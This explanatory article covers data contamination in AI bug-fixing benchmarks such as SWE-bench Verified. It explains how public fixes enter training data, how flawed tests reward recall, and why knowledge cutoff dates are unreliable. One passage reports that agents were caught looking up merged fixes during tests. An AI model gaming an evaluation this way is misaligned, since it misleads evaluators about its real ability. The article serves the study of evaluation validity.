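# Data contamination and knowledge cutoffs in tests of AI bug-fixing agents

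## How bug-fixing agents are tested and what contamination means

A coding agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Developers and outside testers score these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. The best-known benchmarks consist of real bugs reported and fixed years ago in public software projects. AI companies also train their models on the code of those projects. Data contamination is the presence of a test task, its fix, or close traces of either in a model's training data. An agent may then pass a test partly because of its training data, and its score will overstate how well it repairs bugs that are new to it. One common safeguard is to compare the date of a fix with the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its developer gives for the end of the training data.

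### One task from bug report to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the model for most later bug-fixing benchmarks. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each project keeps its code in a repository, which records every change as a commit. Users report bugs or request features in issues. Developers submit fixes as pull requests, and the project's maintainers merge the ones they accept. Each task pairs an issue with the merged pull request that resolved it.

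The task django__django-11099 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django keeps its bug reports in its own tracker rather than on GitHub, and Grosse reported a flaw in the rule for valid usernames there, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. The rule was the regular expression `^[\w.@+-]+$`, a pattern that text must match. It was meant to allow only alphanumeric characters and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so the rule accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with the stricter `\A` and `\Z`. During review, a contributor found that `^` already behaved like `\A` here, and the merged fix changes only `$` to `\Z`, in two places. That human-written fix is the task's gold patch, the reference solution.

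To build a task, Jimenez and colleagues reset a copy of the repository to the commit the pull request was based on, which restores the bug. The pull request's changes to test files become the task's tests, and its other changes become the gold patch. The agent receives the issue text and the old code, and must write its own patch without seeing the tests or the gold patch.

Most pull requests cannot serve as tasks. The team started with 93,139 and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that touched test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the gold patch, and discarded candidates that would not install or run or in which no test went from failing to passing. Among the remaining tasks, the median issue is 140 words long, the median codebase has nearly 400,000 lines, and the median gold patch changes about 15 lines. Much of the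 work is therefore localization, which means finding the files and functions that need changing.

The grader automatically adds the hidden tests to the old code, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, check that the patch has broken nothing else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and a patch must pass all of them. The resolve rate, the field's standard metric, is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch passes every hidden test. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) found it in 76.4% of the papers surveyed.

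The grade depends only on how the patched code behaves, so a patch that the model recalled from training scores the same as one that the agent worked out from the code.

The resolve rate has two other limits. First, passing the tests is a lower bar than acceptance by the project. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports this finding based on reviews by maintainers. Second, the rate measures a model together with its scaffold, the program around the model with its prompts, tools and step limits. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which resolved 23% of tasks with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. Two published scores can therefore differ by ten points even when the model and its training data are the same.

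### The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified

Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, the agent must deal with an ignored `copy` setting in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The hidden test passes only if the agent's code gives a deprecation warning in the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion that the agent never sees.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 professional developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for such faults. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings on each question and removed any task that scored 2 or 3 on either. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of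 the tasks. It then built a set of 500 from the remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would take an engineer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random. GPT-4o's best resolve rate was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were still invalid after the screening, but the true figure is probably higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the post in which the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set even if every task outside the audit is sound.

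These faults may favor contaminated models. In one audited task, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent working only from the issue will fail unless it happens to choose that name, while a model trained on the merged code might reproduce it.

Verified is also narrow. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of its tasks come from Django, 87% are bug fixes, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. All of the material had been public for some time when Verified was released, and OpenAI warned at the launch that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated.

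Two similar benchmarks include Java bugs. René Just, Darioush Jalali and Michael Ernst published Defects4J, a database of real faults in Java programs, in 2014, long before anyone tested language models as repair agents. Multi-SWE-bench applies SWE-bench's method to several languages and, according to Jiang and colleagues, developed from a Java version.

### Contamination and three things that resemble it

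The field has no agreed definition of contamination, as *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. A formal one appears in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025). Exact contamination exists when some item *d* belongs to both the training data and the test data:

∃ *d* : *d* ∈ *D*<sub>train</sub> and *d* ∈ *D*<sub>test</sub>

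Syntactic contamination exists when a test item matches a training item after a change of form, such as rephrasing.

This definition is still too narrow for bug fixing, because the answer is a few changed lines that can also appear in places unrelated to the benchmark. For example, the corrected username pattern is in the source code that Django publishes alongside its documentation. A developer could delete every copy of SWE-bench from a training set and still leave that line in. The wider definition therefore includes close traces of a task or its fix.

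**Memorization** is a property of the model rather than of the data. It is the ability to reproduce specific training content that the model could not infer from the prompt. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) illustrates this with a training example that asks for the value of 2<sup>100</sup>. A model trained on that example may give the right number, but so would any model that can multiply, so the right answer alone is not evidence of memorization. Likewise, if an agent writes `\Z` after reading Grosse's report, its answer is not evidence about its training data. Reproducing a fix is evidence of memorization when the prompt contains only the task's label. OpenAI found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the label, produced the username fix down to the line numbers.

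Contamination does not guarantee memorization, and neither guarantees a higher score. The cleanest demonstration is an old one. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained versions of BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test items from text-classification tasks. They left other test items out, then fine-tuned the model on the task in the usual way and took two differences:

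- *mem* = accuracy at filling in the label of seen items − the same for unseen items, before fine-tuning
- *expl* = accuracy on the task for seen items − the same for unseen items, after fine-tuning

*Mem* measures memorization, and *expl* measures exploitation, the actual gain in score. With 200 copies of the test items in the training data, *mem* reached 60% and *expl* almost 40%. With 100 copies in a much larger body of clean text, *mem* was 15% and *expl* under 1%, so the model had retained some labels but gained almost nothing from them. When the test items came early in training, *expl* rose as high as 17% while *mem* stayed below it, so asking the model for the labels understated how much they had helped.

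These were small models picking labels, so the percentages are weak evidence about a modern agent editing a large codebase. The distinction between memorizing an answer and scoring higher because of it still applies. Testing whether a model can recite a fix doesn't measure how much exposure to the fix raised its score, and exposure may have helped even a model that can't recite it.

**A solution in the issue text** puts the answer in the model's prompt. Grosse's report, for example, contains a working fix. Jimenez and colleagues excluded comments written after work on the pull request had begun, to avoid giving solutions away, but reporters often propose a fix in their opening message. A manual check of the successful patches from an early agent running GPT-4 found that, for 32.67% of them, the solution was in the report or its comments. Some researchers call this a leak. Brand and Denain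 disagree because many projects ask reporters to suggest a fix, so an agent working on a new bug would often get the same help. They are right about contamination, since a suggested fix makes a task easier for every model, including one trained before the bug existed. But it also makes evidence of contamination harder to interpret, because a patch that closely resembles the gold patch may do so as a result of the issue text.

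**Finding the fix during the test** requires no memory either. An agent with internet access can look up the merged pull request, and one with the project's full history can read the later commit. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination and has caught agents doing it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses "search-time contamination" for the same problem in agents that answer questions by searching the web. The shared word "contamination" can cause confusion, because looking up a fix and having trained on it have different causes and remedies. CAISI points out that an agent can look up a fix that appeared after its model's release, which could not have been in the training data. Testers can prevent lookups by isolating the agent, as in the runs Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes, which had no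 network access and all later project history deleted, but isolation doesn't help if the fix was in the training data.

### Why exposure matters when nobody cheated

The bugs in these tests, such as the username bug, have already been fixed, so an agent's resolve rate is useful as an estimate of how often it would fix bugs it has not met. That estimate is sound only if the old bugs fairly represent the new ones. Exposure to the old bugs in training undermines this, even when developers act in good faith. OpenAI compares it to students seeing an exam's questions and answers beforehand. They may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who did not see them.

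A little arithmetic shows why the score alone cannot reveal the problem. Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent would resolve without any exposure, and let *h* be the share of the remaining tasks that exposure lets it pass. If exposure never hurts, the measured resolve rate is

*R* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

An agent with *p* = 60% and *h* = 25% scores 70%, the same as an agent with *p* = 70% and no help from exposure. The second agent should do better on a company's private code written after both models were trained. The benchmark would still rank agents correctly by *p* if *h* were the same for every model, but there is no reason to expect that, because developers train on different data and, as Magar and Schwartz found, the gain from exposure varies with the size of the model and the number of copies.

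People can disagree about what counts as an unseen bug. A model trained on years of Django code will know the framework's layout and conventions even if a particular fix was not in its training data. For someone who maintains Django, that familiarity counts as skill, because it will help the model fix new bugs there. It helps much less with a company's closed code, and Brand and Denain suspect that familiarity makes the benchmark easier than unfamiliar private repositories of similar complexity. A high score may therefore be a good predictor of performance on new bugs in the same twelve projects but a poor one for bugs elsewhere, even if the model has not memorized any fixes.

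## How public fixes reach training data and raise repair scores

After maintainers merge a bug fix, the corrected lines stay in every later version of the project until somebody rewrites them. The release notes may mention the change, and other developers copy the code into their own projects. If researchers use the bug as a benchmark task, they publish the fix again as the answer key. Any of this material can end up in a training set, but the sources vary widely in how much they reveal about the fix, and so in how much they could help an agent tested on the same bug.

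### Where the copies are

Public fixes reach training data mainly through routine data collection. Developers of code models collect repository snapshots, copies of a project's code as it stood on one date, and they prefer recent ones. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained on old code tends to call functions that libraries have since abandoned. The Stack and The Stack v2, two large public collections of code for training, therefore contain the latest version of each project's main branch. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) points out that code from GitHub also features prominently in the training data of Meta's LLaMA, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex.

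A benchmark task uses a project's code from just before a fix, but a training snapshot usually dates from years after it. In the task astropy__astropy-12907, from the astronomy library Astropy, the whole fix replaces `1` with `right` in one assignment, so that a function copies a matrix into place instead of filling the space with ones. Wu and colleagues found the corrected line, unchanged, in a later snapshot. Such a file doesn't mark the line as a fix or link it to a bug report. But the merged pull request also added its tests to the repository, so a snapshot can contain the hidden tests too.

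Commits and pull requests are richer because they show the old and new lines side by side, next to a message that often names the bug. It is unclear how many companies train on them, because most do not publish their training data. In OpenAI's recall experiment, models reproduced details of bug reports word for word, which is an indirect sign that some do. Source code doesn't normally include bug reports, so that text probably came from an issue page, a pull request or a copy of the benchmark.

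Release notes describe changes in prose and tie them to a version number. They rarely contain the code of a fix, but they often name new functions and parameters, and knowing those names can be enough for an agent to pass a test.

Developers also copy whole projects, either as forks (linked copies on GitHub) or by pasting the code into their own repositories. Many of these copies never receive updates, so a fix that the original project has since rewritten can remain in an old copy and enter a training set from there.

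The benchmark itself can also enter training data. A SWE-bench record holds the issue, the gold patch and the tests together, so a model trained on it gets both the question and the answer. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched for 83 software-engineering benchmarks in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model released in May 2023. They name direct inclusion of benchmark data as one cause of high overlap. Overlap was highest for QuixBugs, a set of 40 small buggy programs, all of which were in the data.

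Testing agents creates more solutions. Teams that want a place on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard submit their agents' patches, which go into a public archive. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) compared the per-task results of 155 submissions. Based on the paper's averages, the top 30 submissions include about 11,000 patches that pass the hidden tests, or about 22 per task. Many of these look different from the gold patch, so a developer who removes only the gold patches from a training set will leave them in. Whether any developer has trained on the archive is unknown.

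Finally, developers train coding models on repair tasks after the initial training on bulk text. Some have the model imitate successful agent runs. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward when its patch passes. This practice can raise a score without any leak. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, that resolved 66.2% of Verified after fine-tuning on successful runs from SWE-rebench, a large collection of similar tasks. Interpreting such a result requires knowing whether the practice tasks overlap with the test. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that none of the repair tasks used for training shared a repository with any of three software-engineering benchmarks. This rules out one route for leaks in that training run, but the check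 doesn't cover the bulk code in the model's earlier training.

### Two counts of the overlap

Most companies keep their training data private, so researchers can count overlap directly only in public collections. Wu and colleagues searched one such collection, The Stack v2, for the projects and patches of six bug-fixing benchmarks. It holds about 7.5 million Python and 8 million Java repositories, with data up to September 2023.

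| Benchmark | Language | Tasks | Projects in The Stack v2 | Fixes in The Stack v2 | Fixes only in outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 500 | 100% | 78.9% | 3.2% |
| BugsInPy | Python | 500 | 100% | 67.0% | 3.3% |
| BugSwarm | Python | 170 | 85.2% | 77.0% | 3.5% |
| Multi-SWE-bench (Java part) | Java | 128 | 100% | 62.4% | 10.8% |
| Defects4J | Java | 835 | 100% | 71.8% | 10.2% |
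| GrowingBugs | Java | 1,839 | 97.8% | 78.0% | 11.6% |

For Verified, this comes to about 395 of the 500 fixes. All of the benchmark's projects are in the collection, so developers had probably rewritten or removed most of the missing fixes by the time of the snapshot. The last column gives the share of fixes that are absent from the project's latest version but remain in old copies elsewhere. This share is about three times as high in Java, which Wu and colleagues attribute to more copying of code between Java projects.

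Zhou and colleagues arrived at a far lower number. They found 53 of the 500 Verified tasks in StarCoder's training data, or 10.6%, and 8.7% of the tasks in the full SWE-bench. The two results look contradictory, but they count different things. Wu and colleagues asked whether the code of the fix is somewhere in the collection. Zhou and colleagues asked whether a benchmark sample and a training file are near-duplicates of each other. They cut each text into overlapping pairs of tokens and compared the two resulting sets, *A* and *B*, by their Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either:

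*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If *J* was above 0.7, two annotators read the texts and decided whether they were duplicates. For Verified, the software flagged 59 cases and the annotators confirmed 53.

This measure can never exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. Suppose a benchmark sample contains 300 distinct token pairs, and all 300 also occur in a training file that has 3,000. *J* is only 0.1, even though the training data contains every pair in the sample. In a repository snapshot, a fix is normally a short part of a long file, so this method will almost always miss it.

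The dates matter too. StarCoder's code comes from 2015 to 2022, and SWE-bench appeared in 2023, so none of the 53 matches can be a copy of the benchmark itself. The 10.6% is therefore no guide to how many such copies are in the training data of a model built in 2026. (The two teams also disagree about StarCoder's data: Wu and colleagues list the model as trained on The Stack v2, Zhou and colleagues on the first version of The Stack. Zhou and colleagues must be right, because StarCoder came out four months before The Stack v2's cutoff.)

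The 78.9% figure is the more relevant one for judging whether a current model's training data included the fixed code. But it doesn't measure any commercial model's training data, because developers may filter out some projects or collect many more copies. It also doesn't show what a model retained from one corrected line among millions of files.

### What memory can supply during a repair

An agent has to find the faulty code, write a change that works, and write it in a form that passes the hidden tests. Having seen the public fix in training could help at each of these steps.

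A model that remembers which file the fix changed can skip most of the search for the faulty code, but exposure to the fix in training doesn't guarantee that the model will remember. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 Verified bugs that all ten leading submissions failed to fix, even though the models had probably seen the fixes in training. In 16 of the 30, the agent edited the wrong place. One of these bugs needed a one-line change in the function `_get_timezone_name`, but the agent changed `_prepare_tzname_delta` instead. Another eight ended in partial fixes, often because the agent had found only some of the faulty places. The models apparently didn't reliably remember where these fixes belonged.

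A fix is easiest to recall when it is small. In the Astropy task, a model that remembers the corrected line has the entire solution, and even a vague memory may be enough to choose between two candidate patches. Remembering the fix helps little when the issue already contains the answer. Wu and colleagues examined 61 bugs that all the leading submissions had fixed, probably without having seen the patch. In 21 of them, the issue text contained hints at the solution.

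Names are the hardest part of a fix to get right without remembering it. An agent can work out from the code that a function returns the wrong value, but not what a developer chose to call a new function several years ago. In the pylint task that depends on the name `get_annotation`, an agent that picks another name fails even if its code does everything the issue asks, because Python stops with an error when the test file tries to import the missing function and never runs the tests in that file.

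In a Django task, django__django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for by name. OpenAI published part of the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while solving the task. The model wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", inferred that the code was from just before that change, and decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behavior. OpenAI traces this to knowledge of Django's release notes. The case is unusually clear because the model wrote down the fact it was using and its rough date, while a patch alone would have shown only that it chose the right name.

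One of OpenAI's first signs of contamination in its own models was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks the company had identified as almost impossible to solve fairly. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI's report. But OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31. It published the reasoning for only one of them and had no unexposed version of GPT-5.2 for comparison. The model may have solved some of the other 30 by lucky guesses, or some may have been easier to solve fairly than the reviewers thought.

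### Why flawed tests make memory more valuable

The serious faults that OpenAI's reviewers found in 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks fall into three groups:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforce a detail of the implementation that the issue leaves open, as with `get_annotation`. OpenAI calls these tests narrow.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the issue never mentions. OpenAI calls these tests wide.
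- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

One benchmark task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The merged pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests are too wide and cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. A model that had memorized the finished function could write all three fixes, including the two that the description leaves out.

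OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so its percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu cover all 500 tasks. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's issue and tests and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models answered no. On tasks with known answers from earlier human audits and agent results, this method caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 Verified tasks, or 23%. In one of them, Django crashes when a user submits a date with an enormous year. A fix only has to stop the crash to resolve the issue as written, but the test also requires the code to return the exact string "0-0-0".

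On average, the top 30 submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap stays above 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests; 61% passed. Most of these patches had therefore failed on details that the issues left open.

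A typical top submission leaves about 127 of the 500 tasks unresolved. By the averages above, about 81 of those are flagged and 46 are not. Nearly two thirds of the remaining points are therefore on tasks where good engineering may not be enough, and where an agent has to guess the missing detail, infer it from the project's conventions, or remember it. This is the best argument for OpenAI's claim that further gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure, because an agent that has already solved most of the fair tasks has few other ways to improve its score.

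The same data also suggest that models remember these details inconsistently. Nearly 80% of the Verified fixes are in The Stack v2, and the required details are mostly in the fixed code or its tests. If exposure reliably gave models these details, the top submissions should pass most of the flagged tasks, but they fail 69% of them. Remembering some fixes can raise a model's published score on Verified, while flawed tests can lower it by rejecting correct work. Accepting the patches that passed the loosened tests would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each top submission, or up to 12 percentage points. Readers can't tell from the published score alone which effect is larger.

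*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), an October 2026 study with authors from IBM, looks specifically at the problem of missing names. It compares the code before and after the merged change and keeps each new name that the fix and the tests have to agree on:

[def(new code) ∩ use(new tests)] ∪ [def(new tests) ∩ use(new code)]

def(·) is the set of names that a change defines, and use(·) is the set it refers to. The original developer chose the names in the first bracket, such as `get_annotation`, freely, but the tests require them. The researchers found at least one such name in 66 of 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. They had chosen tasks whose fixes introduce new names, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. The resolve rate rose when they gave agents a short list with each name, its file and how to call it, but no description of what the code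 should do. Remembering the names could help in the same way, since it would supply the same information.

SWE-bench Pro gives its agents a list of requirements and interfaces for this reason, but it has similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation to use it. A revised edition, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or retired 480 of the 731. Better tests make remembering a fix less useful, because an agent no longer needs to know an arbitrary name. But the fixes still predate the models, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges, and a model can still recall where the bug was and how the developers solved it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that even a new task can have weak tests, so exposure and test quality need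 separate checks.

### The score as a mixture

Let *c* be the share of a benchmark's tasks that were in a model's training data. The overall score is a weighted average of the resolve rates on seen and unseen tasks:

*S* = *c* · *p*(seen) + (1 − *c*) · *p*(unseen)

Suppose an agent has seen 80% of a benchmark's tasks (*c* = 0.8), and resolves 75% of those and 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 60% = 72%. If the unseen tasks are a fair sample of future bugs, the agent will fix 60% of those bugs, so the benchmark overstates its ability by 12 percentage points.

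It is tempting to conclude that exposure added those 12 points. That would be right only if the seen and unseen tasks were equally hard for a model that had seen none of them. Let *q* be the share of the seen tasks that the same agent would have resolved without the exposure. The gap then has two parts:

*p*(seen) − *p*(unseen) = [*p*(seen) − *q*] + [*q* − *p*(unseen)]

The first bracket is the effect of exposure, and the second is the difference in difficulty between seen and unseen tasks. If *q* is 70% in the example, exposure raised the rate on seen tasks by 5 points and the overall score by 4. The other 8 points are there because the seen tasks were easier to begin with. A tester can measure *p*(seen) and *p*(unseen) but can't observe *q*, because nobody has a copy of the model trained without those files.

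The second bracket is probably not zero. Wu and colleagues split Verified by whether each fix had survived in the code up to a model's cutoff. For most of the recent models, 326 fixes had survived and 174 had not. The benchmark's human annotators had estimated that 42 of the 500 tasks would take an engineer between one and four hours. Of those 42, 25 are in the group of 174, so these longer tasks make up 14% of that group but only 5% of the other. Even a model with no memory of the fixes would therefore do worse on the 174 supposedly clean tasks.

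In *LessLeak-Bench*, a version of StarCoder scored 4.9 times as high on leaked problems as on the rest of APPS, a benchmark of programming puzzles. Popular puzzles get copied more often and may also be easier, so some of that difference could be unrelated to memorization.

Researchers can get around this problem by deliberately training models on known material. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analyzed 74 small models that other researchers had trained this way. They measured how much each model's accuracy differed between the original test questions and rephrased versions, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. Training on the test questions widened this difference by 18.7 points on average, while training on legitimate practice questions narrowed it by about one point. *ALIAS* (2026) uses a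 similar design for TLA+, a language for describing how software should behave. It fine-tunes models on known tasks to separate the effect of memory from the difficulty of working with unfamiliar names. It is relevant to repair because 78 of its 111 task descriptions leave out a name that the grader requires. Neither experiment involves an agent searching a large codebase, so the effect sizes don't carry over to Verified.

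The value of *c* is also uncertain because it depends on what counts as seen. If exposure adds 5 points on each seen task, it inflates the score by about 4 points when *c* = 0.79 and by about half a point when *c* = 0.106. The effect per task would also change with the definition, because a complete benchmark record with the issue, patch and tests should help a model more than a single corrected line in an old file would.

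### When contamination changes the ranking

If exposure raises every agent's score equally, the ranking stays the same. Two agents swap places only when the weaker one gains more from exposure and the difference in gains is larger than the difference in ability. Suppose the invented agent above, which would resolve 68% without exposure and gains 4 points from it, competes with a rival that would resolve 70% without exposure and gains only 1 point. The rival is better at repair but ranks lower, at 71% against 72%.

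Xiao and Cheng found little sign of this in practice. They ranked 47 public models by their scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, then again by their scores on rephrased questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect cheating, since a model deliberately trained on the mathematics benchmark's test questions fell 17 places on that benchmark. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when half the models got an unfair advantage of about 16 points.

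That is reassuring for broad comparisons across dozens of models of very different strength, but much less so for the top of a coding leaderboard. The 47 models are old, from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and none of the four benchmarks involves fixing bugs. Leading coding agents also score very close together. Two of the ten top submissions that Wu and colleagues examined scored 373 and 372 out of 500, a difference of one task, so remembering a single parameter name could decide which ranks higher.

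Researchers who want to compare scaffolds often run them all on the same model. *ARISE* (2026), which gives agents a map of the repository to help them locate bugs, argues that because every version it tested used the same model, contamination is constant and can't explain the differences between them. Using one model does rule out the possibility that a scaffold wins only because its model saw more of the answers. But contamination could still distort the size of the difference, because a tool for locating bugs is of little use when the model already remembers the location. If a tool would add 12 points on new bugs, and the model knows the location in half of the benchmark's tasks, the benchmark may understate the tool's benefit, showing a gain of only about 6 points.

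Comparisons between repair tools are most uneven when one tool can't memorize anything. For years, researchers used Defects4J to test programs that search for a patch by following fixed rules or analyzing the code. Zhou and colleagues note that these programs have no training data for fixes to leak into. When a language model outscores them on Defects4J, memorization may have helped it, because 71.8% of the benchmark's fixes are in a public training collection.

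## What a knowledge cutoff date says about what a model has seen

When testers can't search a model's training data for a bug fix, they compare dates instead. If the model's developer stopped collecting data before anyone published the fix, the fix can't be in the data. This reasoning is sound, but the model and the bug each have several dates that testers could use.

### The dates that developers publish

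Developers publish a cutoff mainly to warn users that a model may be wrong about anything more recent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers don't intend it as a guarantee for testers. Its meaning also varies, and it may cover only pre-training, the long first stage of training on bulk text, and leave out data from later stages.

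Anthropic separates two dates. The training-data cutoff is where the data ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which users can depend on the model's knowledge. The training-data cutoff is the one that matters for contamination. The two dates are often the same. *Claude Fable 5.1*, an Anthropic documentation page, gives June 2026 for both. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, the reliable date is February 2025 and the training data runs to July 2025. The dates are easy to confuse because Anthropic's developer documentation explains "knowledge cutoff" as the reliable date, while its help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, uses the same phrase for the July date. A tester who relied on the February date would treat a bug fixed in May 2025 as new to the model, even though the training data runs two months past the fix.

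OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a single cutoff of April 30, 2026. But its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI crawled the web until about May and collected some training data as late as August 6, more than three months after the stated cutoff. The collection date is only the latest date the data could have been created, because a file that OpenAI downloaded in August could be years old.

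EU law requires this summary from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires it to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It doesn't have to list individual works, and OpenAI describes the sites it crawled only by category. A tester can learn from the summary that Astra's training data includes source code, but not whether it includes Django's.

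Other companies publish less about their cutoffs. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for official cutoff dates for ten models. They found none for four Qwen models. For DeepSeek's models, they found only a May 2025 date for some material and a rough crawl period of 2024 to 2026. Google gives a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that the model's knowledge of some subjects stops in January 2025.

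Asking a model for its cutoff date doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found that xAI's Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than xAI's stated date. Models can also fail to report information they have learned. When Li and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an answer to questions about events from January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra chose it 96.4% of the time. When they required it to pick one of four options, it got 53.8% right, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, a month after its stated cutoff. It gave the correct day once they told it that its cutoff was November. Newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, so the model could have guessed the day,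 and its answer doesn't prove that it was trained on later data.

### Why one model has several cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, made the first systematic measurement of the gap between stated dates and what models have absorbed. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find it, they took about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a copy of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every copy. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of *N* tokens, the word fragments that models read:

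perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>) ]

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, tends to be low when the text closely resembles something in the training data. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexity of text from each month, dropping the most extreme 2.5% of values at either end, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

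The method worked for models trained on the Pile, an open dataset. They best matched Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy, which its creators had deliberately included three times. The RedPajama models best matched articles from mid-2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

The RedPajama data is public, so the team could look for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in it came from versions older than 2023, mostly through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl from 2023 still picks up websites that copied an article in 2016 and never updated it. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses many. One dataset kept two documents that differed only in their spacing.

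This kind of effective cutoff doesn't show which tasks a model hasn't seen, because it reflects the most common version of a text in the training data rather than the latest. The RedPajama models trained on the 2023 articles, so a tester who used mid-2019 as the cutoff would count almost four years of seen text as unseen. The same may well be true of source code, where old copies of a buggy file could outnumber copies of the corrected one. That could be part of why agents fail on bugs whose fixes were probably in their training data, but Cheng and colleagues tested only Wikipedia and newspaper articles.

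*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extends the method to five more models. The method can't be used on many others because it requires the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide. Other researchers therefore ask questions tied to particular dates and look for the date after which the answers get worse.

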